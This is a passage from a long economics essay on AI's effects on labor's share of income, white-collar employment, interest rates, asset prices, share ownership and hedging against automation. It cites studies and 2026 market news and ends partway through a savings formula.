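AI probably did not cause all of the recent decline in labor's share. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares this decline with earlier recessions and recoveries. Labor's share usually jumps in a recession, falls in the recovery and rises again late in the expansion, and so far it has followed the first two steps since the pandemic. As after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, the decline happened within industries rather than because spending moved to industries where labor's share is lower. The economists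 see little reason to expect a new pattern. However, they divide the economy into only fourteen sectors, so a shift from one software company to another would count as a change within an industry.

Garga and Olivei find that technological change explains some of the differences between industries since the pandemic, while a rise in market power on its own explains little, though technology could still have increased some firms' market power. AI may also have contributed to productivity growth, which has been 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Indeed Hiring Lab lists early AI adoption as one possible reason for the faster growth, along with better use of existing workers. But Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's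 income is at a record low*.

Employment figures might show displacement sooner. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms not hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

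The most common alternative explanation is that firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and have been correcting the mistake. That can explain why employment fell, but a correction should return it to the old trend, not leave it 1.5 million below. Higher interest rates are a more plausible alternative, because they hit technology and finance hard at about the same time. The trend may also be overstated. If it covers 35 million jobs and overstates their normal growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, it would produce a gap of about 1.5 million in seven years without any effect from AI.

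Studies that compare workers within the same company account better for interest rates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work, after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it, and pay hardly changed.

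A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. But it mainly measured the effect on people who already had jobs, so it would largely miss young people whom nobody hired. The two findings are compatible, and both concern much weaker AI than firms can use now.

Barr similarly sees signs that AI may replace younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he said there has been "relatively little displacement" so far, and that AI has raised demand in some sectors and created new occupations, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

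Even real displacement on this scale would barely change labor's share. Suppose AI eliminated all 1.5 million missing jobs, each job would have cost $120,000 in pay and benefits, output did not fall, and nobody found other work. Employers would save $180 billion, about 0.7 percent of nonfarm business output. Losses among young workers would have an even smaller effect. If 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs earn 1 percent of all pay, losing 13 percent of their pay would lower labor's share by less than 0.1 percentage points. For several years, AI could therefore seriously harm people trying to start a career before the national figures showed it.

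AI can also lower labor's share without replacing anyone. Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026) points out that the share can fall without income moving from workers to owners. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $54. A new AI industry then adds $5 of income and pays $1 of it to its workers. Labor's share falls from 54 to 52.4 percent, but no worker earns less.

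Krugman argued in October 2026 that data centers crowd out houses and factories, which he expects to push labor's share down further. If 60 percent of spending on houses ended up as pay, against 20 percent of spending on data centers, lowering labor's share by one point would require moving about $600 billion a year from houses to data centers. That is a lot even for the AI boom, and some of the money for data centers would not otherwise have been spent on houses or factories. The argument therefore makes a stronger case that labor's share will fall than that it will fall a lot. It also suggests that AI may hurt construction workers as well as office workers.

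### How to tell AI from the older causes

A further fall in labor's share of national income would be weak evidence of a new cause, because each of the older causes could also produce it. The causes differ in their effects on prices, individual firms and particular groups of workers.

| Cause | Prices in the affected industry | Labor's share within a typical firm | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
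| AI takes over tasks | Fall relative to other prices | Falls in firms that adopt AI | People whose tasks AI can do, especially new hires |
| Dominant firms grow | Usually fall or hold steady | Changes little | Workers at smaller competitors |
| Firms gain power over customers | Rise relative to costs | Falls | No particular occupation |
| Production moves abroad | Fall | Falls in firms that import | People who make goods that can be shipped |
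| Workers lose bargaining power | Change little | Falls | People whose jobs paid a premium |

Some of these signs can mislead. If most of AI's effect comes through new companies that hire very few people, labor's share will fall because sales move between firms, as in Autor's data. Researchers would then have to check whether the growing firms use AI to do work that their competitors pay people to do. Prices may also not drop if a few AI suppliers keep the savings, and automation would then look like market power.

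The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar firms in the same industry, some of which got access to capable AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a contract with a particular software supplier. If AI is displacing people, the early firms should produce at least as much as before, hire fewer people into exposed jobs, and pay out a smaller share of their income in wages. Firms that got access later should show the same changes after a similar delay. This would rule out most of the older causes of a falling labor share, because the timing of a tax change or a weaker union would not match when each firm got access to AI.

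Industries where labor's share of income has long been steady would be especially useful for detecting an effect of AI. Manufacturing's labor share has been falling for decades, so a further decline there would be weak evidence of one. A sudden fall in law, accounting or software, along with rising output and falling prices, would be much harder to explain without AI. If labor's share keeps falling just as fast in industries where hardly anyone uses AI, an older cause is probably still responsible.

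## Capital's share, the return on saving and asset prices

Capital's share of income, the return on saving and the price of existing assets can move in opposite directions, though people often confuse them. So even if AI keeps lowering labor's share of income, a saver would not know what the next dollar saved will earn.

### A share, a return and a price

Capital's share of income can rise while the return on capital falls. In the earlier example, where capital per worker quadrupled at an elasticity of 1.5, owners' share grew from 33 to 44 percent, but each unit of capital earned 43 percent less. Owners as a group got richer because they saved a great deal. A family that earned $800 a year from its capital and saved nothing more would end up with about $450 a year.

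Asset prices can fall while the return on new saving rises. Suppose a workshop rents for $5,000 a year and investors want a 5 percent return, so it sells for $100,000. Automation then makes workshops more profitable, and the rent rises to $7,000. But people can now earn 10 percent by buying new robots, so nobody will pay more than $70,000 for the workshop. Its owner earns 40 percent more in rent but has lost 30 percent of the workshop's value. Someone with $70,000 still to invest now earns $7,000 a year instead of $3,500.

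If interest rates had dropped to 2.5 percent and the rent had stayed at $5,000, the building would have sold for $200,000. The owner would have been twice as rich on paper, and the next buyer would have earned half as much in rent per dollar invested.

These swings are largest for things that people cannot quickly make more of. If anyone can build a robot for $10,000, robots will not sell for much more than that for long, however much they earn, because a higher price leads people to build more.

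### Why expected growth could raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or human extinction. People save partly to spend more in the future, and they have little reason to save for that purpose if they expect to be ten times richer in a decade, or not to be alive. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

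The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. The impatience term, ρ, measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, including because they might not be alive later. The last term, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, a person who is twice as rich values another dollar half as much. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

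To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of long-run growth by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. This is good evidence that real rates rise with expected growth, but the effect is weaker than the example assumes, and changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in rates. No country in the data expected growth close to 30 percent. The evidence on extinction is thinner and comes from individuals. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

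Expected growth may not raise interest rates. People who expect growth but fear they will miss out may save more, which lowers rates. Chow and colleagues also cite Trammell's result that if new products keep making an extra dollar worth having, people have no reason to save less as they get richer. Trammell and Imas disagree about what people will buy, and the answer affects interest rates as well as wages.

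The effect on share prices is less certain than the effect on interest rates. If a company's dividends grow at rate g forever and investors want a real return of r, its shares are worth the yearly dividend divided by r − g. Faster growth raises dividends, but it also raises r. Suppose a share pays $1 a year, dividends grow with the economy, and growth jumps from 1 to 5 percent. When γ is 1, the two effects cancel and the share stays at $100. When γ is 2, r rises from 3 to 11 percent and the share falls from $50 to about $17. Even if capital's share of income jumped from 40 to 100 percent at the same time, multiplying the dividend by 2.5, the price would fall from $50 to about $42.

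When γ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices instead. Macroeconomists usually assume that γ is above 1, while economists who study asset prices usually assume that it is below 1, so theory alone does not show whether explosive growth would benefit shareholders. Chow and colleagues add that a government might seize a company that built AI powerful enough to cause such growth, or that the company might have promised to give away most of its profits.

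### Automation, wealth and the return on it

Automation could also raise returns because firms want more machines. In the standard growth model, one household lives forever and saves more whenever the return rises above its discount rate, until the extra capital pushes the return back down. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) replaces that household with people who die and whose successors start with nothing. Each generation must build its savings from scratch, so people will hold a larger stock of capital only if the return is permanently higher.

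In their model, the return on saving equals the rate at which people discount the future plus the product of the death rate, γ and capital's share of income after depreciation. With a death rate of 2 percent and γ at 2, a rise in capital's share from 25 to 35 percent would raise the return by 0.4 percentage points.

This is a modest gain, but it compounds over a lifetime. Moll and colleagues find that, among people who earn the same wage, income gaps at the top widen as capital's share rises. When the share is 25 percent, someone at the threshold of the richest 0.1 percent has about 3.2 times the income of someone at the threshold of the richest 10 percent. When it is 35 percent, the ratio is 5. The higher return also holds back wages.

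Moll and colleagues estimate that the automation of routine jobs explains about 60 percent of the change in relative wages in the United States since 1980. To get this figure, they assume that this automation caused all of the fall in labor's share since then, which is more than the evidence supports. Their claim that returns rise is more robust, though it depends on how much people leave to their children. If families passed on everything, the model would become the standard one. Safe interest rates also fell for decades while routine jobs disappeared. That doesn't refute the theory, because the owner of a business or a portfolio of shares can earn much more than a government bond pays, but the gains may have gone only to people willing and able to take risks.

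Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, expects the return on saving to end up lower. In his model, workers own nothing and spend their wages, while owners value wealth for its own sake. The richer owners are, the more they save and the lower the return they accept. If they would want 6 percent without this effect but accept 4 percent at their present wealth, they would accept 2.4 percent at three times that wealth. As AI takes over tasks, more income goes to owners, who save much of it. Because they then accept a lower return, it becomes worthwhile to hold far more AI capital than anyone would hold today.

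The economy in Caballero's model can therefore settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and a higher interest rate, the other with much more AI capital and a lower rate. If investors forecast accurately, it stays in the first. It reaches the second only if investors overestimate for a while what AI capital will earn. Their optimism raises the price of capital, firms build more of it, and the interest rate rises during the boom. If firms have built enough by the time investors realize their mistake, prices fall back but the capital remains, sustained by the lower interest rate. Otherwise the economy returns to the first state.

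The price of a unit of capital is the same in both places, because in the long run it only has to cover the cost of replacing what wears out. So owners who financed the boom at high prices take losses even if it succeeds. Workers end up with a smaller share of income but higher wages, because in the model firms add ordinary machinery along with AI. The model shows that this outcome is possible, but Caballero illustrates it with example numbers and does not estimate how likely it is.

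These theories differ mainly in who saves. If nearly everyone expects to share in the growth, people save less and rates rise. If the gains go to people who already save most of what they earn, rates can fall. In a model by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate drops close to zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Chow and colleagues and Caballero both expect rates to rise while people are still building the machines, so a rise now would not be evidence for one theory over the other.

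### How bonds reacted to new AI models

If new AI models change what investors expect of the economy, government bond yields should move, even though these bonds have nothing to do with AI companies. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2025, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*) looked at US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To test whether any movement was more than chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same years.

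Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and barely moved around the other 13. So yields responded to good news about AI in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predict.

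The statistical evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced changes as large as those around all 30 releases about 4 percent of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side, and about 13 percent of the time with a window of 30. For the 17 encouraging releases, the figures were under 1 percent and 4 percent. Leaving out two or three well-chosen dates can make the result insignificant but does not reverse it. The estimated size of the effect is harder to believe. Thirty drops of 0.1 percentage points would add up to 3 points, yet ten-year yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so either something else pushed them up between releases or the estimate is too large.

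Andrews and Farboodi also calculated what the falls would mean if bond prices reflected the outlook of a single typical household. The average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. All 30 releases together would have lowered it by 1.5 points, eliminating most normal growth. Alternatively, the average release would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme event, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Caballero's, in which good news for AI makes wealthy savers richer, so they buy more bonds.

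Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer another explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If that were the main reason, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released models that anyone could download, which is harder to fit with any of these explanations.

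The S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, showed no unusual movements around the releases, apart from brief ones early in the window. This suggests that AI progress may not translate directly into gains for shareholders.

### Interest rates and AI shares in 2026

Yields nevertheless rose sharply in 2026. In a March interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in at least 20 years. By mid-August it had passed 3 percent, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). In September, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.65 percent, the highest since 2008, according to Yang Chen (杨宸) in *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高*. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*,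 compared ordinary and inflation-protected bonds and found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February came from the real rate, not expected inflation.

The rise hurt people who already held long-term bonds. A bond that makes a single inflation-protected payment in 30 years loses about 7 percent of its price when its yield rises from 2.75 to 3 percent, even though the payment is as safe as before.

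Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the higher rates to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. 金融界 reported that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government's deficit, however, was heading for $1.9 trillion, and investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate. AI is therefore probably one cause of the rise, but it may not be the main one.

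In March, Halperin took a real rate near 3 percent, far below the 31 percent in the example, to mean that investors put little weight on explosive growth in the next few decades. But 31 percent is too high a benchmark if investors are merely unsure whether such growth will come. Suppose they see a one-in-five chance that AI will make a bond's single payment in 30 years worthless to them, because everyone will be either dead or so rich that the money makes no difference. They would pay a fifth less for the bond, which raises its yield by only about 0.75 percentage points. Bond prices can therefore rule out that investors are confident of explosive growth, but not that they see a real chance of it.

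AI shares fell during the autumn. On December 4, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.4 percent to 24,187 and Nvidia fell 7.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle, which builds data centers for AI companies, reached its lowest price in more than three years. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributed the market's drop more to a report that Nvidia was delaying its quarterly filing.

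The ten-year yield fell from 5.08 to 5.02 percent that day as investors moved into government bonds, so higher interest rates cannot explain the losses. Investors must have lowered their forecasts of AI companies' profits or become more worried about the risks. Neither would mean that AI has stopped improving. OpenAI's revenue depends on its competitors' prices as well as on what its models can do, and a late filing is not evidence about whether machines can replace workers.

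### Paying too much for a technology that works

An investor can be right about AI and still earn very little if the share price already reflects its promise. Suppose a company makes a profit of $1 a share, pays no dividends, and increases its profits by 20 percent a year after inflation for ten years, to about $6.20 a share. Few companies ever do that well. If investors then pay 20 times profits for the mature company, its shares are worth about $124. An investor who bought at $30 earned 15 percent a year, while one who bought at $100, when everybody already expected the company to do well, earned 2.2 percent. That is less than the 2.65 percent that the government offered on its inflation-protected bonds in September.

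That happened to many people who invested in the internet in the late 1990s. The Nasdaq lost almost 80 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015, although the internet changed the economy about as much as enthusiasts had hoped. Cisco, which makes equipment that carries internet traffic, had about three times as much revenue in 2025 as in 2000, but its share price did not return to its 2000 peak until December 2025. Caballero cites work by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showing that prices can rise and fall this way even if investors aren't foolish. While nobody knows how profitable a new technology will be, the chance of enormous profits supports a high price, and the price drops once people learn that the profits will be good but not enormous.

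High share prices also attract competition by making it cheap for firms to raise money for more data centers. As more are built, each is likely to earn less unless demand keeps up. Some investors may accept a low expected return because AI shares would pay off just when their wages collapsed, an idea that *Hedging the Singularity* explores. For other investors, the case for buying depends on how much of AI's success the price already includes. If the dot-com years are a guide, users of the data centers may gain more from them than the investors who paid for them.

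## Which kinds of capital would gain, and who can buy them

A saver can miss AI's gains by paying too much for assets or by owning the wrong ones. Most families' capital consists of a home, a retirement account and some money in the bank. Automation would affect each of these differently, and some of the capital that might gain most belongs to companies whose shares the public cannot buy.

### Houses, land and bonds

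Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost the worst kind of capital to own when automation arrives. It doesn't help anyone make robots, chips or energy, and although the very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, they won't bid up the price of a million ordinary houses around Kansas City. Buyers are paying partly for an aging building and largely for living near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to become less valuable.

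Rognlie found that owners of housing have gained as land became scarcer. Whether they keep gaining depends partly on whether people will still pay to live in popular places when fewer of them have a job to go to. Homeowners in a town full of office workers are most at risk, because they could lose their pay just as their house loses value. A mortgage makes this worse. If a family owes $240,000 on a $300,000 house, a 10 percent fall in its price wipes out half of the family's $60,000 in home equity.

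Someone who has paid off a mortgage and stays in the house can get by on much less income than someone who rents, whatever happens to house prices. A house may therefore be a poor way to invest in AI and still help a person who loses a job.

Land could gain more than houses if robot factories and solar panels eventually cover much of the world. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median US house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But natural resources earn 5 percent of income, and that share shows few signs of growing, so the gains could take a long time to arrive. Even a tenfold rise in the price of pasture over forty years would be growth of only 5.9 percent a year. Buyers also have to guess which land the machines will need, and Trammell and Patel think some machines could end up in international waters or in space.

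Bonds pay a fixed income, so their owners get no part of any rise in profits. Economists disagree about whether bonds are a good investment because they disagree about future interest rates. People who lock in today's yields will do well if rates end up low, as in Caballero's model, but badly if rates rise, as Chow and colleagues expect.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*, reports Musk's argument that robots will produce goods faster than the supply of money grows, so prices will fall. If prices fell by 3 percent a year for twenty years, a dollar would buy 84 percent more than it does now. Cash and ordinary bonds would then be excellent savings, so falling prices would be a reason to keep saving. A central bank could prevent the fall in prices by creating more money.

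### Shares, chips and electricity

Trammell and Patel think it is safe to say that companies as a whole will earn more, so a fund that owns shares in all of them should pay higher dividends. They accept that share prices could fall, as Chow and colleagues warn. It is harder to predict which companies will gain. Trammell and Patel cite historical work finding that most of the profits from a new technology go to the owners of things it makes more useful, rather than to its developers. Railroad owners, for example, gained less than the people who traded goods carried by rail. A broad fund owns shares in both the companies that make AI and those that use it, so its investors do not have to guess which will gain. Trammell and Patel add that developers still tend to do better than the average firm.

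Chips earn money only for a short time. If a $30,000 chip loses 30 percent of its value in a year, the figure Trammell and Patel cite, it has to bring in $10,500 that year after running costs for its owner to earn 5 percent. The rent on an old chip can recover, as it did for Nvidia's H100 in 2026 after falling steeply. But high rents lead companies to build more chips, and in Restrepo's model of AGI, owners of compute get richer only by adding more of it.

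Electricity may stay scarce for longer, because power plants and grid connections take years to build. American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states for the oil rather than the workers, according to Trammell and Patel. Local people may not get the income, since foreigners own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. Few savers can buy a chip or a power plant, but anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in the companies that own them. The prices of those shares already reflect high expectations, and many fell sharply this autumn.

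### Who owns shares now

Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans held no stocks in 2022 and that this figure had been falling. By 2025 it had risen, with 44 percent of families holding none, even through funds or retirement accounts, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026). Beren's figure comes from a survey that the Federal Reserve runs every three years, and the latest round is presented in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

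Most families that own shares own few. Only 19 percent hold shares in individual companies. Their median holding is $30,000, but the average is $524,300 because a few portfolios are very large. Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* that the richest tenth of households own 88 percent of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts. Trammell and Patel gave 93 percent for 2023, so ownership may be a little less concentrated than they thought. Retirement accounts probably spread ownership a bit further.

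Suppose AI moves $1 trillion a year from wages to shareholders, and $600 billion of those wages had gone to the poorest 90% of households. If the new profits are divided in the same proportions as stocks held outside retirement accounts, these households would get back $120 billion, a fifth of what they lost.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were in the same fund, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher because poorer families own kinds of capital that would gain less. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While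 Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) cites Federal Reserve data showing that affluent families are much more exposed to stocks than middle- and working-class families.

That exposure helped the rich get richer while share prices rose. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of American households' wealth at the end of 2025 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026), compared with about 27 percent at the height of the dot-com boom. The top 1 percent now hold 32.5 percent of all household wealth and the bottom half 2.3 percent (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). This concentration also means a crash would cost the rich the most.

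Young people have the most future wages to lose and own the fewest shares to make up for the loss. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the youngest families' wealth fell between 2022 and 2025, while families headed by someone aged 75 or over became the richest group.

### Companies the public cannot buy

Trammell and Patel expect AI start-ups to gain more than established companies, and the owners of these start-ups are mostly founders, early employees and rich investors. When their essay came out in December 2025, a 401(k), the American workplace retirement account, could not hold shares in Musk's AI company xAI, but a sultan could invest in the company.

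That example is now out of date. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. They opened at $150, and Musk's wealth grew by about $180 billion in a day, according to Rogelberg. In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier initial public offering, including SpaceX's $75 billion. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, have been public for years.

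OpenAI is the most important American AI developer that is still private. It filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but had not listed by early December. Savers can own a little of OpenAI indirectly, because Microsoft holds a stake and nearly every broad stock fund holds Microsoft.

Public investors still got access to Anthropic late. The company was valued at $965 billion when it filed for its IPO in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Its shares began trading at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, which briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The jump was worth about $28 billion to those who had received shares at the $83 offer price, usually large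 investors and the banks' favored clients. Someone who bought when trading began got none of that gain, and paid a price that valued the company at about twice what it had been worth five months earlier.

Trammell and Patel report, citing an official statistic, that the fraction of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They got these figures by dividing the market value of private companies' shares by the assets of all companies. That ratio also rises when share prices rise in general, even if private firms are no larger a part of the economy.

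Comparing shares with shares avoids this problem. The Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Closely Held Corporate Equities; Liability, Market Value Levels* (2026) puts the value of private companies at $1.5 trillion at the end of 2000 and $11.7 trillion at the end of 2025. Its *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Market Value Levels* (2026) puts the value of all companies at $13.4 trillion and $72 trillion on those dates. Private companies therefore went from 11 to 16 percent of the total. Public shares were unusually expensive in both years, which makes private companies look small. Between 2002 and 2022, two years when the market was low, private companies went from 14 to 19 percent. Their portion grew by about 5 percentage points, not 11, and nearly all of that growth had happened by 2015.

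Most private companies also have nothing to do with AI. According to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate equities* (2026), S corporations made up about 80 percent of the value of private companies at the end of 2025. A dentist who takes part of her pay as profit might own one. Start-ups backed by investment funds cannot be S corporations, so they fall in the remaining group, which is worth only $2.7 trillion. By June, investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI together at about $1.8 trillion, counting OpenAI at the $852 billion reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). The case that the public is missing out therefore depends on a handful of huge AI companies, and the national statistic provides little evidence either way.

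It is uncertain whether such companies will stay private. Trammell and Patel argue that outsiders struggle to assess a firm whose value lies in secret technology, and that publishing the details would help its rivals, so large investors who can inspect the firm will pay more for it than the public would. The blogger betterthanrandom, in *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, notes that far fewer companies have gone public since 2021, and that the software company Databricks raised $4 billion privately in its twelfth lettered funding round.

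The 2026 listings, however, suggest that AI developers now need more money than private investors will easily provide. SpaceX and Anthropic raised $156 billion in six months. That could change if wealth becomes very concentrated because, as Trammell and Patel point out, few companies would bother to go public to raise the small amounts that everyone else could invest.

### Shares as insurance against losing a job

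A risky asset can make its owner safer if it pays off when other income disappears. Suppose a translator buys shares in AI companies. If AI disappoints, the shares fall but the translator keeps working. If AI takes over translation, the wages stop but the shares may rise. An engineer at an AI company who owns the same shares could instead lose both job and savings in a bad year for the industry.

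*Hedging the Singularity*, by Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen, models this kind of insurance. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests, and they derived the mathematics, wrote the code and drafted the text. He chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. In the base case, the leap raises the economy's output by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of consumption, so the household consumes 25 percent less (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Public AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent. Because total dividends also grow, these companies' dividends become 3.2 times as high, while other companies' become 1.2 times as high. At the risk aversion the model assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much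 to the household after the leap as before.

Investors therefore pay more for AI shares. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1 percent, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times, a ratio of 2. At half a percent the ratio is 1.4, and at a tenth of a percent it is 1.1. The insurance is less valuable if a leap could cause human extinction, because no one would be left to benefit from it. If one leap in five killed everyone, the ratio at a 1 percent chance would fall to 1.7.

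In the 1 percent case, AI shares return about 5.9 percent in a year without a leap and other shares return about 9.7 percent, so owners of AI shares give up nearly 4 percentage points a year for this insurance. The insurance also requires a large investment. The table shows how much a household would have to invest beforehand to receive an extra $10,000 a year in dividends after the leap.

| What the household buys | Dividends after the leap | Cost of an extra $10,000 a year |
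|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 3.2 times as high | $120,000 |
| A fund of all public shares | 1.5 times as high | $306,000 |
| Other shares only | 1.2 times as high | $665,000 |

If AI shares were as cheap relative to their dividends as other shares, $60,000 would be enough. If the baker moved all $20,000 into AI shares, the household, which lived on $40,000, would receive about $1,700 more a year after the leap.

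Households cannot fully insure themselves because much of the AI wealth belongs to founders, early investors and companies that do not exist yet. If people could buy those claims too, most of the premium on AI shares would disappear. In a more extreme scenario, output grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves, and demand for insurance is so strong that it would exceed the supply of AI shares at any finite price. Even a wasteful system of public transfers would then protect the household better than shares could.

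Chen reports an error in the paper's Proposition 3, according to which a cautious household without full insurance may want to block AI development even when the gains would outweigh the losses. The proposition is correct only if extinction risk is left out, and Chen should have told the agents in the outline to leave it out at that point. The share prices do not depend on the proposition, and solving the model again from its stated assumptions gives the same values, 26.5 and 13.3.

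The model's main weakness is its assumption that a typical household, living largely on wages, sets share prices. In reality, the richest tenth own most shares, and many of them would gain from a leap in AI. They need little insurance against it, so the true premium is probably smaller than the model's. The model's price levels are also unrealistic, since American shares have cost around 50 times their dividends or more for most of the past decade. The factor of two therefore illustrates how insurance could affect prices, but is weak evidence that it has done so.

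### When today's leaders are overtaken

Chen's model also assumes that public AI companies always gain from a leap, but they might not if the leap comes from a company that is still private or doesn't exist yet.

Chen built on a 2012 model by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas that centers on this risk. In their model, innovation makes the economy richer, but much of the gain goes to newcomers, who take business from existing firms. Today's investors cannot insure against this by buying a share of the newcomers' future profits, because the newcomers are not yet there to sell it. Investors instead buy shares in companies likely to gain from innovation, and accept lower returns because those shares offer some protection.

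Even a fund that owns every public company can lose out to companies that are still private, as happened with Google, which was founded in 1998 and went public in 2004. Someone who owned the whole American stock market in 1997 owned the newspapers that later lost advertising to Google, but could not buy Google through the stock market until 2004, at a price that already included its early success. Trammell and Patel say that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. Most of these firms are private while they are growing this way.

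Suppose there is an even chance that the leap comes from a private company, in which case dividends at public AI companies don't grow. The household that spent $120,000 on AI shares then has an even chance of getting nothing extra when its wages fall. Buying twice as many shares would double any extra dividends but wouldn't change the chance of getting none. Spreading the money over all public companies protects against one public company overtaking another, but not against a private newcomer.

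Investors cannot buy shares in companies that do not exist yet, but a government's tax on profits will also apply to companies founded later. The government could pay out the proceeds as cash or use them to buy assets for everyone, as supporters of universal basic capital propose.

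## Whether one person should save more

Someone who could buy exactly the right assets would still have to decide how much spending to give up for them. That depends on how much an extra dollar will be worth to them later compared with now.

### The rule for saving

Economists' rule is to keep cutting today's spending until the last dollar given up is worth as much now as what it is expected to buy later. In the simplest version, the rule is

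1 ÷ c₁^γ = β × (1 − p) × E[R ÷ c₂^γ].

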